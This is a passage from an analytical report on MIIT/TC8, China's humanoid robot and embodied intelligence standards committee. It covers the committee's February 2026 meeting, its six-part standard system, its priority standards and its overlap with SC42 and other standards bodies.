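The standards themselves are better evidence. The sector-standard proposals of June 2026 covered after-sales service, connections between robot systems, substations and appliance factories, none of which has an obvious military purpose. China's first national humanoid standards, which came from a different committee, also deal with ordinary performance. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), they call for an unloaded robot to reach at least one metre per second on flat ground and to grasp rigid objects at least 90 percent of the time.

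These examples don't rule out military use. An army could use a robot that walks steadily and picks things up, whatever its designers intended, just as it can use trucks and radios. Cheung makes the stronger claim that the process will make robots dual-use "by design". A requirement that a factory or hospital would have no reason to pay for, such as protection against battlefield jamming, would support that claim, but the published examples include no such requirement.

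Cheung's broader conclusion, that the committee is a means of state coordination, has better support. A ministry official became its chair, ministry institutes supply its deputy secretaries-general, and state-backed centres hold two vice-chair posts. Yin Chengxin, who heads the secretariat's development planning department, told Yang (2026) that China could reshape global competition in humanoid robots by combining the state's power to mobilize resources with the size of its market. Yin also wanted Chinese solutions to become the basis for international standards, much as Cheung had predicted. None of this requires a military purpose, since governments often use standards to help their own industries.

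Cheung's prediction of closer supervision also looks fairly accurate. Yin described plans to trace robots, keep a database of accidents and set up a safety mechanism for admitting products to the market. These measures could protect users but also give the authorities considerable control over the industry.

It is less clear how the committee could impose the mandatory cryptography that Cheung expects. The article calls it a "national" committee, but it mainly writes sector standards, which are normally voluntary. But Yin said the committee had begun preliminary research on several mandatory national standards, and named data privacy as one area that needed them. That work could lead to a binding rule on cryptography, although the committee could not issue one on its own authority.

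## The meeting of 28 February 2026

MIIT/TC8 made its public debut at the HEIS annual meeting on 28 February 2026, nine weeks after its founding. The committee hosted the meeting in Beijing E-Town (the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area), an industrial district in the south-east of the city. This was the first annual meeting, but the members had already met on the day of the founding, when they approved their working rules.

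The meeting almost certainly took place on Saturday, 28 February. *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's CCTV News, begins "Today (28 February)". Xinhua also dates the release to Saturday, and the committee's secretariat gave Yang the date of 28 February. A photo caption in China Daily puts the meeting on Friday, which would be 27 February, but Guo (2026), who took the photograph, gives Saturday in *Humanoid robotics making big strides*.

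The meeting's name also causes some confusion. Robotics and Automation News (2026) uses "HEIS" for the committee itself. The committee also met in Shaoxing from 15 to 17 July, and China Science Daily calls that meeting the committee's 2026 annual plenary, so "annual meeting" could mean either event.

### Who came and what the committee released

Officials, companies, researchers and investors attended, according to CCTV News. Nobody seems to have published a headcount. Robotics and Automation News mistakenly describes the meeting as "bringing together more than 120 researchers, executives, and policymakers". Xinhua and SESEC both report that figure as the number of research institutes, companies and users that helped to draft the 2026 system, and the Robotics and Automation News article later uses it correctly.

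The programme included speeches, the release of several documents and a roundtable on speeding up the industry's development. The press quoted most from the speeches by two of the committee's vice-chairs, Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AgiBot. Reporters also quoted Liang Jing, the secretary-general, and Jiang Lei and Xiong Youjun, the vice-chairs from the two innovation centres.

The committee released four documents:

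- the 2026 system, which divides the field into six parts
- a first list of priority standards, 52 of them by SESEC's count
- the *人形机器人身份管理机制建设合作倡议*, an initiative on managing the identities of humanoid robots
- the *人形机器人与具身智能产业安全发展倡议*, an initiative on the safe development of the industry

CCTV News's Chinese wording makes clear that the committee issued the two initiatives under the heading "high-quality development". Some English accounts, including SESEC's and GMT8 Press' *The annual conference on the standardization of humanoid robots and embodied intelligence* (2026), can be read as describing a third initiative on that subject.

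### The two initiatives

An initiative (倡议) is a public appeal and, like a standard system, binds nobody.

GMT8 Press gives the fullest account of the committee's requests, summarizing a report in the telecoms newspaper *People's Posts and Telecommunications News*. In the identity initiative, the committee called on all parties to work together on a system for managing the identity of humanoid robots. In the safety initiative, it called on them to strengthen the industry's defences against risk and to advance safety standards alongside new technology. Both requests are general, and the published summaries mention no deadline, technical method or body that would hold the data.

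It's also unclear whether anyone signed. GMT8 Press names the committee as the issuer of both texts, and CCTV News, SESEC and China Daily don't name any company or agency as a signatory. Most likely, the committee addressed the whole industry and did not collect pledges on the day. In June, more than 30 leading makers signed up to promote a more definite scheme, with a written standard and a registration platform, according to People's Daily Online's *人形机器人有了“身份证”* (2026).

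The committee could probably only make a voluntary appeal on identity in February. SESEC's list of projects, published after the meeting, still has the standard on managing humanoids over their whole life cycle in preliminary research. Through the appeal, companies learned what was coming before there was a text to follow. A company that wanted a say in the committee's later work would also have had some reason to cooperate.

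More work had gone into the safety initiative. The China CEPREI Laboratory, another name for the ministry's Fifth Institute of Electronics, became co-leader of the safety working group. According to Robotics and Automation News, its work there covers physical safety, network and data security, the safety of a robot's behaviour, and ethics. Liang told the Global Times in *加速技术迭代，筑牢安全底线* (2026) that safety would come first because humanoids in homes would be in close and frequent contact with people. In a CCTV interview published in English as China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will speed their use* (2026), Liang and Jiang also asked for rules on batteries and hardware reliability. They expected such rules to raise public trust and so bring robots into use sooner.

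### The figures behind the case for standards

Most reports of the meeting repeated MIIT's figures of more than 140 makers and 330 models. Vice-minister Zhang Yunming had presented these figures at a government briefing on 21 January, five weeks before the meeting, according to Gasgoo's *MIIT Clarifies Next Key Priorities for Humanoid Robots*. He also said at the briefing that the ministry planned to release guidelines for a comprehensive standard system.

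Reports differ on whether 330 is the total number of models released by the end of 2025 or the number released that year. Gasgoo gives it as a cumulative total, as do Jia and Ma (2026) in *Data in China*. But Xinhua's *China's first national standard system for humanoid robotics* (2026) says makers released all of them "within the 12 months" of 2025. The cumulative reading is safer, since Gasgoo was reporting the briefing itself. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the total had passed 400 by July 2026, which MIIT said was over half of the world's models.

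The January figures average a little over two models per maker. They don't show how many robots the makers built or sold, or how many of the models left the laboratory. They support the complaint about fragmentation, but variety is also to be expected in a young industry where makers haven't yet found out which designs work best, so the figures alone aren't enough to judge whether the time was right for common rules.

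Public attention was another reason to act. Humanoids had performed on the televised Spring Festival gala less than two weeks before the meeting, and Zheng Xiaodan, who runs the embodied robotics business at the online retailer JD.com, told Guo that sales of robotics products had surged afterwards. In their CCTV interview, Liang and Jiang advised the public not to expect too much in the short term, and warned that robots would struggle in ordinary homes until data, computing power, AI models, hands and electronic skin had all improved. Jiang and other experts at the meeting expected the first large markets to be factories, warehouses that sort mixed goods, and inspection and security.

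### Wang on factory work

Wang showed film of robots assembling parts in factories. Wang said Unitree had spent several years trying to get its robots into real factories and wanted humanoids to handle jobs with many steps. Wang considered industry-wide standards "absolutely essential" for that. According to Guo, Wang's priorities were common definitions of tasks, common ways of evaluating robots, and safety standards.

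Wang's emphasis on long jobs makes sense, because small failure rates add up. Suppose a job has 20 steps, such as fetching a part, turning it the right way round, fitting it and fastening it, and a robot succeeds at each step 99 times in 100. If the steps are independent, it will finish the whole job only about 82 times in 100. One maker could advertise 99 percent and another 82 percent for equally good robots, because one counted steps and the other counted finished jobs. A factory manager who wants to compare the two needs an agreed definition of the task and of success.

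The argument explains less well what holds robots back. An agreed test would help the manager identify the better robot, but it would not improve either one. A factory that buys all its robots from one supplier can also write its own definitions into the contract without waiting for a committee. Buyers urgently need industry-wide standards once they compare suppliers or use several makers' robots on one line.

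### Peng on touch

Peng told the meeting that in 2024 and early 2025 robot makers had competed over whose robot walked most naturally, according to Xinmin Weekly's *中国正式进入机器人时代* (2026). Robots could now perform acrobatics, and he thought they were agile enough for practical use. He said Chinese companies would next compete with each other and with leading foreign companies over whose robots did the most useful work.

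Peng's main example was touch. Peng had analysed a large number of industrial jobs and found that nearly 80 percent of the tasks "where humans excel but traditional automation struggles" depended strongly on it. When pushing a soft cable into a socket, for example, a person feels the plug catch and adjusts, while a conventional robot arm repeats the same movement whether or not the plug is straight. Peng attributed this difficulty to the lack of standard technical approaches for touch sensors.

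The 80 percent figure excludes work that machines already do well and work that people do badly, so it does not mean that 80 percent of all factory work depends on touch. The reports of the speech do not include the number of jobs Peng examined, the industries they were in, or the criteria for a strong dependence on touch, so the figure is best treated as an experienced engineer's estimate.

Even if the figure is right, it shows that touch matters, not that missing standards are the obstacle. Jiang's mention of electronic skin among the bottlenecks suggests that the sensors might not be good enough yet. Sensors also work in different ways. Some measure how pressure changes an electrical property of the material, while others use a small camera to film a soft skin from the inside as it deforms. Their outputs are so different that AI trained on one kind can't readily use data from the other,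 and Peng's complaint is strongest here. But a standard that picked one design now could shut out a better one later. Standards for testing sensors and describing their data would avoid much of that risk, because they leave the design open.

Wang and Peng both run companies whose robots the standards will cover, and as vice-chairs they help decide what the standards should be. This is common in technical standardization, since the people who know most about a product usually work for someone who sells it. But it gives them a reason to prefer tests that their own robots pass and interfaces that they already use. A robot maker would also benefit from interchangeable touch sensors, which would make it easier to get suppliers to compete. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but neither speaker was neutral about the need for standards.

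### Problems from the production line

The discussions among company founders were more concrete than the speeches. Several addressed consistency, meaning whether robots of the same model behave alike. Chen Jianyu, founder of the robot maker Robotera, described a batch in which a few robots walked badly. After a long search, the company found that a worker had applied the glue poorly while assembling the motors. Other, unexpected faults appeared only after long use. Chen recommended quick revisions and a running record of past mistakes, like the notebooks in which Chinese pupils collect their wrong answers.

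Gao Jiyang, founder of another robot maker, Galaxea, added that a large AI model can amplify slight mechanical differences between robots. The same command then produces a different movement on each machine, so makers have to calibrate sensors, structure and software together.

Wang Zhongyuan, director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, said the field lacked both good data and data standards. Companies record and label what their robots do in different ways, so they can't use each other's data and each has to repeat the work.

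Standards would help much more with some of these problems than with others. A shared data format would directly address Wang Zhongyuan's complaint. An interface standard would not have helped with Chen's faulty robots, but a walking test could have caught them before they left the factory. Careful supervision of the gluing would have caught them earlier.

Zhao Tongyang, founder of the Shenzhen company EngineAI, said that a carmaker can choose among dozens or even hundreds of experienced suppliers for each part, while a humanoid maker has only a few. Common interfaces could well help, since a supplier that can sell the same joint to ten customers has more reason to build a factory for it. Liang made much the same argument to the Global Times.

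The participants disagreed about how close the industry was to mass production. MIIT had called 2025 the first year of mass production. Xiong thought 2026 might be the first year, and said many humanoids were still samples fresh from the laboratory. Zhao said the industry was far from mass production by the standards of carmaking. They probably meant different things by the term. The disagreement matters because standardizing parts saves the most money when companies make many of them and does the most harm when products are still changing.

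Products were changing quickly. Zhao estimated that a humanoid stays competitive for one or two years at most, which makes it hard for the maker or its suppliers to invest in large volumes. Liang described how the committee would keep up, with a fast track for urgently needed standards and a way of updating the system as technology changed. Jiang told Xinhua that the committee aimed to finish each standard within six months. Six months would leave little time to settle disputes between companies, but if a standard took the 18 months allowed at national level, some of the robots in Wang's film might already be out of date when it arrived.

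## The standard system released at the meeting, and who drafted it

The 2026 system sorts the standards the field needs into six parts, and the committee has a working group for each. CCTV News published the fullest official description on the day of the release, with about a sentence on each part. It lists subjects, such as dexterous hands, but no individual standards. Projects that MIIT and other bodies proposed or started in 2025 and 2026 give a better idea of what each part could cover, although the committee doesn't appear to have publicly assigned them to parts.

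### The six parts

Common foundations, the subject of WG1, are general norms that the other standards rely on, such as a shared vocabulary. A scale for grading what robots can do would also fit in this category. Xinhua's *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (2026) mentions that MIIT's draft guideline of August 2026 includes grading methods and rules for giving each robot a unique code. With a grading scale, a hospital could ask for a robot of a certain grade instead of writing its own list of abilities. This would work only if the grade came from a test that any competent laboratory could repeat.

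Brain-like and intelligent computing, which WG3 handles, covers the AI for a robot's "brain" and "cerebellum" and the computing behind it. If someone asks for a cup, the brain plans how to fetch it and the cerebellum moves the joints. According to SESEC, this part also covers data throughout its life cycle and AI models from training to everyday use.

One example is a specification for collecting data, a sector-standard project under CESI that was awaiting approval when SESEC listed it. Suppose two companies record their robots folding shirts. One records the angle of every joint 30 times a second and marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The other records 100 times a second, adds the force at the fingertips and doesn't mark failures. Neither company can add the other's recordings to its own training data as they are. A specification could settle what to measure, how often, and how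 to label the result.

WG2 deals with limbs and components, including the torso, arms, legs, feet and dexterous hands, as well as modules for actuation (the motors and gears that move a joint), perception and communication. The touch sensors that Peng wanted standardized fall under WG2, as does the wrist connector. Yin Chengxin of the committee's secretariat told Yang that parts makers urgently needed common mechanical and electrical interfaces and common performance tests. With a shared test, a robot maker could check before changing suppliers whether the new hand grips as well as the old one.

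WG4 covers complete machines and systems, including whole robots, their system software, and the coordination of software with hardware. *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* (Tang, 2026) reports two proposals that would fit this part of the standard system, one on systems for connecting humanoids and one on automated battery swapping. Battery swapping shows why standards for parts are not enough. A battery may pass every test on its own, but the swap may still fail because the robot stops in the wrong posture, or loses power halfway through and falls over.

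WG5 handles applications, which cover the development, operation and maintenance of robots in particular settings. Liang Jing, the committee's secretary-general, told the Global Times that each setting would have its own requirements for functions, suitability and safety. Electrical substations, for example, mostly use wheeled or tracked inspection robots, which cannot reach about 30 percent of the inspection points, according to Tang. Humanoids might be able to walk to some of those points, but Tang calls the lack of standards a bottleneck for their use in substations. The proposed substation standard would define terms, set technical specifications in eight areas, and set rules for the whole deployment process. It would help a grid company decide which robots to admit.

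WG6 is responsible for safety and ethics throughout a robot's life, including physical harm, data and behaviour. Its work would include limits on how hard an arm may press against a person and rules on who may watch a home robot's camera footage. The August draft guideline also includes ethical limits on research and use, and assessments of social impact. Those will be much harder to turn into standards because social impact has no unit of measurement comparable to the newton for force.

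The boundaries between the parts are loose. For example, testing has no part of its own. YD/T 6770-2026, a sector standard on benchmark tests for embodied intelligence, took effect in June 2026. It covers test environments, task libraries, procedures and score calculation, in simulation and the real world, according to Economic Information Daily's *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (2026). It could fit under either common foundations or computing. The proposed substation standard would also overlap with other work, since it would have its own terminology while WG1 works on terms for the whole field. If the two defined "payload" differently, the same robot could have a different payload under each definition.

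### What changed from the 2024 plan

The 2026 system has one more part than the scheme in MIIT's 2024 plan for the committee. The table matches the parts by subject.

| Part of the 2026 system | Working group | Closest part of the 2024 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Common foundations | WG1 | Common foundations |
| Brain-like and intelligent computing | WG3 | No separate part |
| Limbs and components | WG2 | Parts and components |
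| Complete machines and systems | WG4 | Complete machines and key technologies |
| Applications | WG5 | Applications |
| Safety and ethics | WG6 | Safety |

The robot's AI now has its own part in the 2026 system. MIIT had already called standards for perception and decision-making urgent in 2024, but they presumably came under "key technologies", which shared a part with complete machines. That heading is gone. The new part on computing also covers data and the training of AI models, neither of which MIIT mentioned in the text of its 2024 plan. Ethics, which MIIT had left to preliminary research in 2024, is now in the title of a part.

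The attention to data reflects a problem that robot makers often complain about. Several experts named data as the field's main bottleneck in an August 2026 article in China Electronics News, which also published Yang's interview. Gao Jiyang of Galaxea estimated in the article that a person spends about 120,000 waking hours interacting with the physical world by the age of 18. By that estimate, a million hours of robot data would equal the experience of about eight 18-year-olds. Some companies have started programmes to collect that much. Those that can't afford to would benefit most from being able to combine their recordings with other people's.

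The system included data but did not settle who would write the standards for it. Yin told Yang that the six working groups had left a gap in standards for the whole life cycle of data, and that the committee was planning a seventh group to cover its collection, management and use. The committee founded that group in July, less than five months after releasing the system. China Science Daily describes the new group as a way to strengthen the system. A group devoted to AI was perhaps the wrong place for all the work on data, because much of the data comes from hands, whole robots and workplaces, which other groups handle.

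### Why humanoids share a system with embodied intelligence

Liang explained the decision to the Global Times, saying that humanoids are the typical benchmark product of embodied intelligence and the best physical form for it. Liang said a joint system would suit the industry as it is because the two are closely connected technically and commercially.

The technical half of this argument is convincing, since much of a humanoid's AI can run other robots too. With separate systems, two sets of experts would probably have written much the same standard.

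The claim that humanoids are the best form for embodied intelligence is more doubtful, at least in factories. China Electronics News cites figures from the market research firm IDC that put China's 2025 market for industrial robots with embodied intelligence at about 5.74 billion yuan, most of it for applications built on conventional industrial robots. Humanoids were still in demonstration lines and trials, with a market of about 2.11 billion yuan. Liang may have meant the future, when humanoids could use tools and buildings designed for people. But a standard system is supposed to guide work that starts now, and most industrial customers are currently buying other kinds of robots.

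A joint system could therefore neglect robots that aren't humanoids. The part on limbs, as CCTV News describes it, starts with a humanlike torso, then covers arms and legs. A company that makes four-legged robots might find useful standards for joints and sensors there, but little about its machine's body. The part on computing should be more useful to that company.

MIIT's August draft guideline has the same six parts, but its title mentions only the humanoid robot industry.

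### Who drafted the system

MIIT/TC8 organized the drafting, but neither the committee nor the ministry appears to have published a list of the 120-odd participants.

Accounts also differ on how much the participants did. Tang's March article says 120 organizations developed the system together, organized by the committee. SESEC reports that the committee developed it with their participation. China Daily mentions only "input from" institutions, companies and users. The 120 could include both organizations that wrote a whole part of the system and organizations that answered a questionnaire, so the number is better evidence of wide consultation than of shared authorship.

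The best-documented drafter is the committee's secretariat, which CIE hosts. Yin told Yang that the secretariat had worked on the overall design since the committee's founding and had produced the architecture of the standard system, a guide to building it, a layout plan and a list of projects. This is the secretariat's account of its own work, but it is specific and fits the secretariat's role in running the committee day to day.

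The membership list isn't enough to identify the other participants. The 76 people on SESEC's list work for 72 organizations, so even if all 72 helped with the drafting, at least 48 of the 120 participants had no seat on the committee. Some of the 72 may not have taken part, since a seat gives an organization the right to join in the committee's work but doesn't prove that it contributed to a particular document.

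The schedule also suggests that some of the drafting began before the committee existed. Only nine weeks passed between the founding meeting and the release, which is very little time to collect and reconcile the views of 120 organizations. MIIT's 2024 plan referred to earlier research, and the organizations that did it may have shaped the system more than some that joined the committee later, but their names aren't public either.

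Several organizations have a visible connection to the committee or the system without a documented part in the drafting:

- **CESI.** After the meeting CESI promised to coordinate its work with the committee's and said it had led or managed 12 national and sector projects on embodied intelligence. SESEC's account of that statement does not include a claim to have drafted the system. CESI probably did contribute to the computing part, since its experts co-chair WG3, but that is an inference.
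- **UBTech.** The robot maker has a seat and publicly welcomed the system. According to humanoid.guide's *China Unveils National Humanoid Robot Standard System*, an article on a trade site, UBTech called it a signal of systematic state guidance. The article doesn't describe UBTech as a drafter.
- **Unitree and AgiBot.** Their founders' reported remarks at the meeting were about why the industry needs standards, not about who wrote the system.

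Finished standards are much better documented, because a Chinese standard normally names its drafters in the foreword. Beijing Daily could therefore identify the Beijing humanoid innovation centre as the lead drafter of the motion-control part of the first national humanoid standards. Those standards are separate from the February system and come from a different committee, so the centre's role in them is not evidence of who drafted that system. A company that advertises its part in "drafting China's humanoid standards" could mean the national standards, the February system or a sector standard, so a buyer would do well to ask for the document's number.

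The full text of the system does not appear to be public either. humanoid.guide notes that detailed technical specifications have not been disclosed, but a standard system would not normally contain any. The missing level between the six parts and the individual standards matters more, because without it an outsider cannot tell how many standards the committee plans for hands and how many for ethics. That level exists in some form, since the working groups presented their own sub-systems at the July meeting, according to China Science Daily.

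The system is not binding, which makes some of this secrecy less important. Its drafters could still influence which subjects it included and which projects came first. The list of priority projects matters more than the six parts to a company that wants an early standard for its kind of sensor.

### The 52 priority standards

SESEC is the main source for the number of standards on the list. Its article on the system calls the document an initial list of 52 standards, and its article on the committee describes them as "to be developed urgently". CCTV News and China Daily mention a list of key projects without giving a number. The list itself does not seem to be publicly available.

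SESEC names three subjects: safety protocols, data benchmarks and multimodal perception, which combines senses such as sight and touch. These closely match three of the four urgent subjects that Securities Times reported when the committee was founded. SESEC does not mention the fourth, general technical requirements for complete robots, but it may well be on the list too.

The types of the 52 standards and the organizations in charge of them are not known. Most are probably sector standards, since these are the committee's main job and CCTV News reported that the committee would next work on sector standards within the new system. Some could be mandatory national standards, since the committee is also doing preliminary research on those.

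SESEC's article also contains a table that readers could easily mistake for an extract from the list. Its heading attributes the selection to SC42, the national AI subcommittee. The table has 14 projects, although a missing number makes it look like 13. Nine belong to SC42, three to CESI, one to a national committee on data, and only one, a standard on managing humanoids over their whole life cycle, to MIIT/TC8. According to Economic Information Daily, that standard had come out by the start of June, but it is unclear whether it was one of the 52.

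In the table, one of SC42's nine projects, on grading embodied intelligence, is already marked "canceled". A project on the committee's list could also be canceled, or it could be merged with another, or its drafting group could fail to agree. The release of the list in February did not mean that any of the 52 standards was finished.

MIIT's proposals of June 2026, such as those on substations and battery swapping, may include some of the 52 items on the February list. Tang does not link any of the proposals to that list, and a company could have proposed them independently. At the committee's July meeting, the working groups discussed progress on priority projects and plans for them, and collected ideas for new ones. In August MIIT's draft guideline set a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028, nearly twice the number on the February list.

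## The national committees already working on the same robots

SC42, the national subcommittee for AI standards, was finishing a three-day conference on 26 December 2025, the day MIIT founded MIIT/TC8. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). SC42 already had a working group on embodied intelligence, which reviewed drafts at the conference on grading robots' intelligence, building "training grounds" where robots collect data, and giving every humanoid a unique product code. Within a year, MIIT/TC8 had its own standards on all three subjects.

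### Who else has a claim

Five other bodies work on standards for these robots or for the AI and data behind them.

| Body | Parent | Field | Work on embodied intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC42 | SAC/TC28, the national committee for information technology | AI | Nine projects, two of them now published at least in part |
| National robot committee (SAC/TC591) | SAC | Robots | The first six national humanoid standards |
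| SAC/TC609 | SAC | Data | Preliminary research on datasets |
| SAC/TC260 | SAC | Cybersecurity | A technical report on industrial uses |
| MIIT/TC1 | MIIT | AI | Probably the benchmark standard YD/T 6770-2026 |

SC42 covers AI technology, risk management, trustworthiness, governance, and AI products and their uses. MIIT administers SC42's parent committee, TC28, and guides it jointly with SAC, according to SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026*. The ministry therefore has influence over the national committee's work as well as its own committee's.

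TC28 has since formed another group on embodied intelligence, WG 41. More than 90 representatives of robot makers, research institutes and users attended its session at TC28's Standards Week, which ran from 29 May to 9 June 2026. They discussed four new projects: simulation platforms, operating systems, general performance tests, and systems that connect data collection with the training and running of AI models. SESEC lists WG 41 directly under TC28, one level above SC42. TC28 may have moved the subject up because an operating system for robots involves more than AI, but SESEC doesn't explain the change or say what happened to SC42's group.

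The national robot committee's starting point is the machine itself. In August 2023 it set up its first working group, on robot intelligence and information security, at a forum of the World Robot Conference. SESEC reports that an MIIT division director helped inaugurate the group. The Beijing Research Institute of Automation for Machinery Industry was one of the forum's two organizers and most likely hosts the committee's secretariat. The group's remit includes industrial robots, service robots and uses in particular industries. The committee also led the six national humanoid standards that SAMR announced in October 2026 and that take effect on 1 April 2027. Those standards cover perception and decision-making as well as movement, so the committee has also moved into SC42's field.

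The data and cybersecurity committees have done less so far. SESEC lists one TC609 project, which covers the sources and contents of datasets for embodied intelligence and was still in preliminary research. In March 2026 the secretariat of TC260 published *工业具身智能安全标准化研究* (2026), a technical report on security standards for embodied intelligence in industry. TC260 uses such reports to survey risks and recommend future standards, so manufacturers don't have to comply with them. Security will probably become more important, because someone who breaks into a factory robot's software could move its arm as well as steal its data.

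MIIT/TC1 is the ministry's general AI committee, and its stated tasks do not include embodied intelligence. It probably still handled the benchmark standard, because CAICT, the committee's planned host, led the drafting. Press reports on the standard mention the ministry and CAICT but no committee.

CESI connects most of these bodies. It holds posts in MIIT/TC8 and runs the secretariats of SC42, TC609 and TC260. It also drafts sector standards and has its own benchmark for embodied intelligence. CESI therefore has a reason to want standards that refer to its benchmark, and it is well placed to promote them.

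### Nine projects and what became of them

The table of projects that SESEC compiled after HEIS is the best evidence of how far SC42's work overlaps with MIIT/TC8's. The table below shows the progress of SC42's nine projects up to early December 2026.

| SC42 project | Status after HEIS | Later development |
|---|---|---|
| Large-model systems for robots | Open for comment | No publication reported |
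| Embodied intelligence systems | Open for comment | No publication reported |
| Data generation platforms | Open for comment | Published as GB/Z 220-2026 |
| Grading of intelligence | Cancelled | MIIT/TC8 published a grading standard for humanoids |
| Data quality | Drafting | First part published as GB/Z 218.1-2026 |
| Framework and interfaces for embodied agents | Drafting | No publication reported |
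| Trustworthiness | Drafting | No publication reported |
| Training grounds | Drafting | MIIT/TC8 published its own standard |
| Evaluation | Drafting | No publication reported |

SESEC labels almost all of these projects "GB", but none would be mandatory. Each project number contains the letter Z, which marks a guidance document. The two texts that SAMR and SAC had released by September 2026 have the code GB/Z, though some reports call them national standards.

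Companies would be unwise to ignore guidance documents. SESEC argued in its June summary that they increasingly serve as a step towards full national standards and might later support rules on market access. It noted that SAC had featured two sets prominently at a press conference, one on AI agents and one on grading the intelligence of devices such as phones and televisions. SC42's experts had said in December that such documents could become voluntary or even mandatory standards. These comments concerned agents and consumer devices, but guidance documents on robots could become standards in the same way.

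The overlap is clearest in grading. At the end of December 2025, SC42's working group was reviewing a draft with six levels, L0 to L5. SESEC's table, from at most a few months later, lists the project as "canceled". On 16 November 2026, MIIT published a grading standard from MIIT/TC8 that also runs from L0 to L5, according to 中金在线's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026). The standard rates humanoids on perception and understanding, decision-making and learning, performance of physical tasks, and cooperation and interaction.

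SESEC gives no reason for the cancellation of SC42's project. The ministry's committee, MIIT/TC8, may have taken it over, since MIIT founded the committee just before the project disappeared and both groups chose six levels, from zero to five. But that is also the familiar scale for self-driving cars, so they could easily have chosen it separately. The scopes also differ, since SC42 meant to grade embodied intelligence in general, whereas the MIIT/TC8 standard grades only humanoids. SC42's experts may have failed to agree on a scale, which is harder when it has to work for a robot arm, a four-legged inspection robot and a humanoid.

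Both sides now have a text or project on two other subjects, one of which is training grounds. SC42 was drafting a guidance document when MIIT/TC8's standard, SJ/T 12353-2026, came out in November. That standard covers a site's layout, equipment, communications network and safety measures.

The other is training data. SAMR's guidance document GB/Z 218.1-2026 covers the quality of data from real physical environments. MIIT/TC8's SJ/T 12354-2026 covers the management of humanoid training data from collection to destruction, including labelling and quality assessment. A company that records humanoids for training could reasonably consult both. If the two define a good recording differently, incompatible data will again be a problem.

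MIIT must refuse sector standards on subjects that national ones already cover, which should in theory prevent this overlap. But the rule concerns recommended national standards and may not apply to SC42's guidance documents. That would explain how the ministry could approve standards on training grounds and data while SC42 was still working on the same subjects.

### Two benchmarks

China's first sector standard for embodied intelligence is YD/T 6770-2026, which covers benchmark testing and has been in force since 1 June 2026. It did not come from SC42 or MIIT/TC8. CAICT drafted it with more than 40 other organizations, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI Released* (2026).

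The standard tests basic abilities, cognitive reasoning, and the whole loop from perception to action, CCTV News reported on 26 March. For a robot told to clear a table, recognizing a glass would be a basic ability, while working out that a half-full glass has to stay upright would take reasoning. A test of the whole loop would check whether the robot cleared the table without breaking the glass.

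Laboratories can run the tests in a static simulation, a dynamic simulation, a real environment, or some combination of these. Simulation is cheap and easy to repeat, but a robot that can pick up a simulated cable may fail with a real one, which bends and slips in ways the software doesn't reproduce. It therefore makes sense to combine the methods. A laboratory could run thousands of attempts in simulation and then check a smaller number on a real robot.

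While writing the standard, the drafters also built a library of more than 10,000 test tasks, covering 300 types from factories, homes, shops and warehouses. Other tools generate simulated tasks and calculate the scores automatically. This work matters as much as the standard's text, because two laboratories that invented their own tasks would get different scores for the same robot even if both followed it.

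Wei Kai, director of CAICT's AI institute, told Economic Information Daily that a common measure would help developers abandon weak approaches sooner and keep bad products from driving out good ones. Zhu Jie, a vice-president of AgiBot, said it would make robots with different technical designs comparable. Both have an interest in the standard's success, but their argument is sound, if incomplete. One danger is that makers will train their robots for the test. A large task library makes that harder, though a company that obtained the tasks in advance could still rehearse them.

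CESI also has a benchmark, the Embodied Intelligence Benchmark (EIBench), and had released version 1.0 by the time of the HEIS meeting, according to SESEC. EIBench is an institute's product, not a standard, so a company can't declare conformity with it as it can with YD/T 6770.

EIBench is probably part of what SC42's working group called the "Embodied Intelligence Evaluation Benchmark System", although SESEC doesn't explicitly connect the two. The working group planned to base that system on five standards covering trustworthiness, grading, large-model performance, data quality and data collection. The standards were meant to eventually support product certification. The cancelled grading project was one of the five, so the group must either do without a grading scale or borrow MIIT/TC8's, which applies only to humanoids.

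CAICT's standard mainly measures how well a robot performs tasks. The SC42 system also covers the data and models behind that performance, which a buyer can't see in a demonstration. The two benchmarks could complement each other, but a robot maker with a small budget will want to know which score its customers care about, and so far no authority has told it. WG 41's new project on performance tests may add a third option.

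### Are the committees rivals?

SESEC speculates that MIIT/TC8 will complicate the competition with SC42 that began when MIIT founded MIIT/TC1 in 2024, because MIIT/TC8 claims part of the same field. SESEC made this prediction in an article about MIIT/TC8's founding and the HEIS meeting, before the committee had published its November standards.

Those standards make the prediction more plausible. Three of the five cover subjects that SC42 had already started on, and MIIT/TC8 published them less than 11 months after its founding, although SC42's projects on training grounds and data quality were older. Publishing first is an advantage because companies that have arranged their data to suit one standard have little reason to rearrange it for a later one.

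After HEIS, CESI promised to coordinate with MIIT/TC8, including by aligning their standards and evaluation benchmarks. The promise has some weight because CESI runs SC42's secretariat and can act on it. However, SESEC's summary of the promise doesn't include a procedure for deciding which committee gets a disputed subject, and CESI would be unlikely to announce plans to compete with a ministry's new committee even if it had them.

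The people who work on both sides are better evidence. Sun Chuanxing, the CESI engineer, has a role in both SC42 and MIIT/TC8. Dong Jian, who directs CESI's information technology research centre, is on SESEC's list of MIIT/TC8 members and in June chaired a TC28 session on connections between computer chips. Gong Huiqi and Wei Kai of CAICT, the institute behind the ministry's AI committee, also sit on MIIT/TC8. When MIIT/TC8's standard on managing humanoids over their whole life cycle came out, Yu Xiuming, a CESI vice-president, explained to Economic Information Daily why the industry needed it.

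The committees share so many experts that they are unlikely to duplicate each other's work by accident. Sun must have known about SC42's grading project when MIIT/TC8 took up the same subject. Either the committees agreed that SC42 would write general guidance and MIIT/TC8 would write more specific standards for humanoids, or they knew about the overlap and accepted it. The published record fits both explanations.

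Any rivalry is more likely to be among the organizations that do the committees' work (CESI for SC42, CAICT for MIIT/TC1 and CIE for MIIT/TC8) than between SAC and MIIT, since MIIT administers TC28. Each organization gains influence when its committee gets a project, and may later earn income from testing and training. MIIT could settle most disputes among them, but it might prefer to let them compete for a while and then promote whichever standard companies use.

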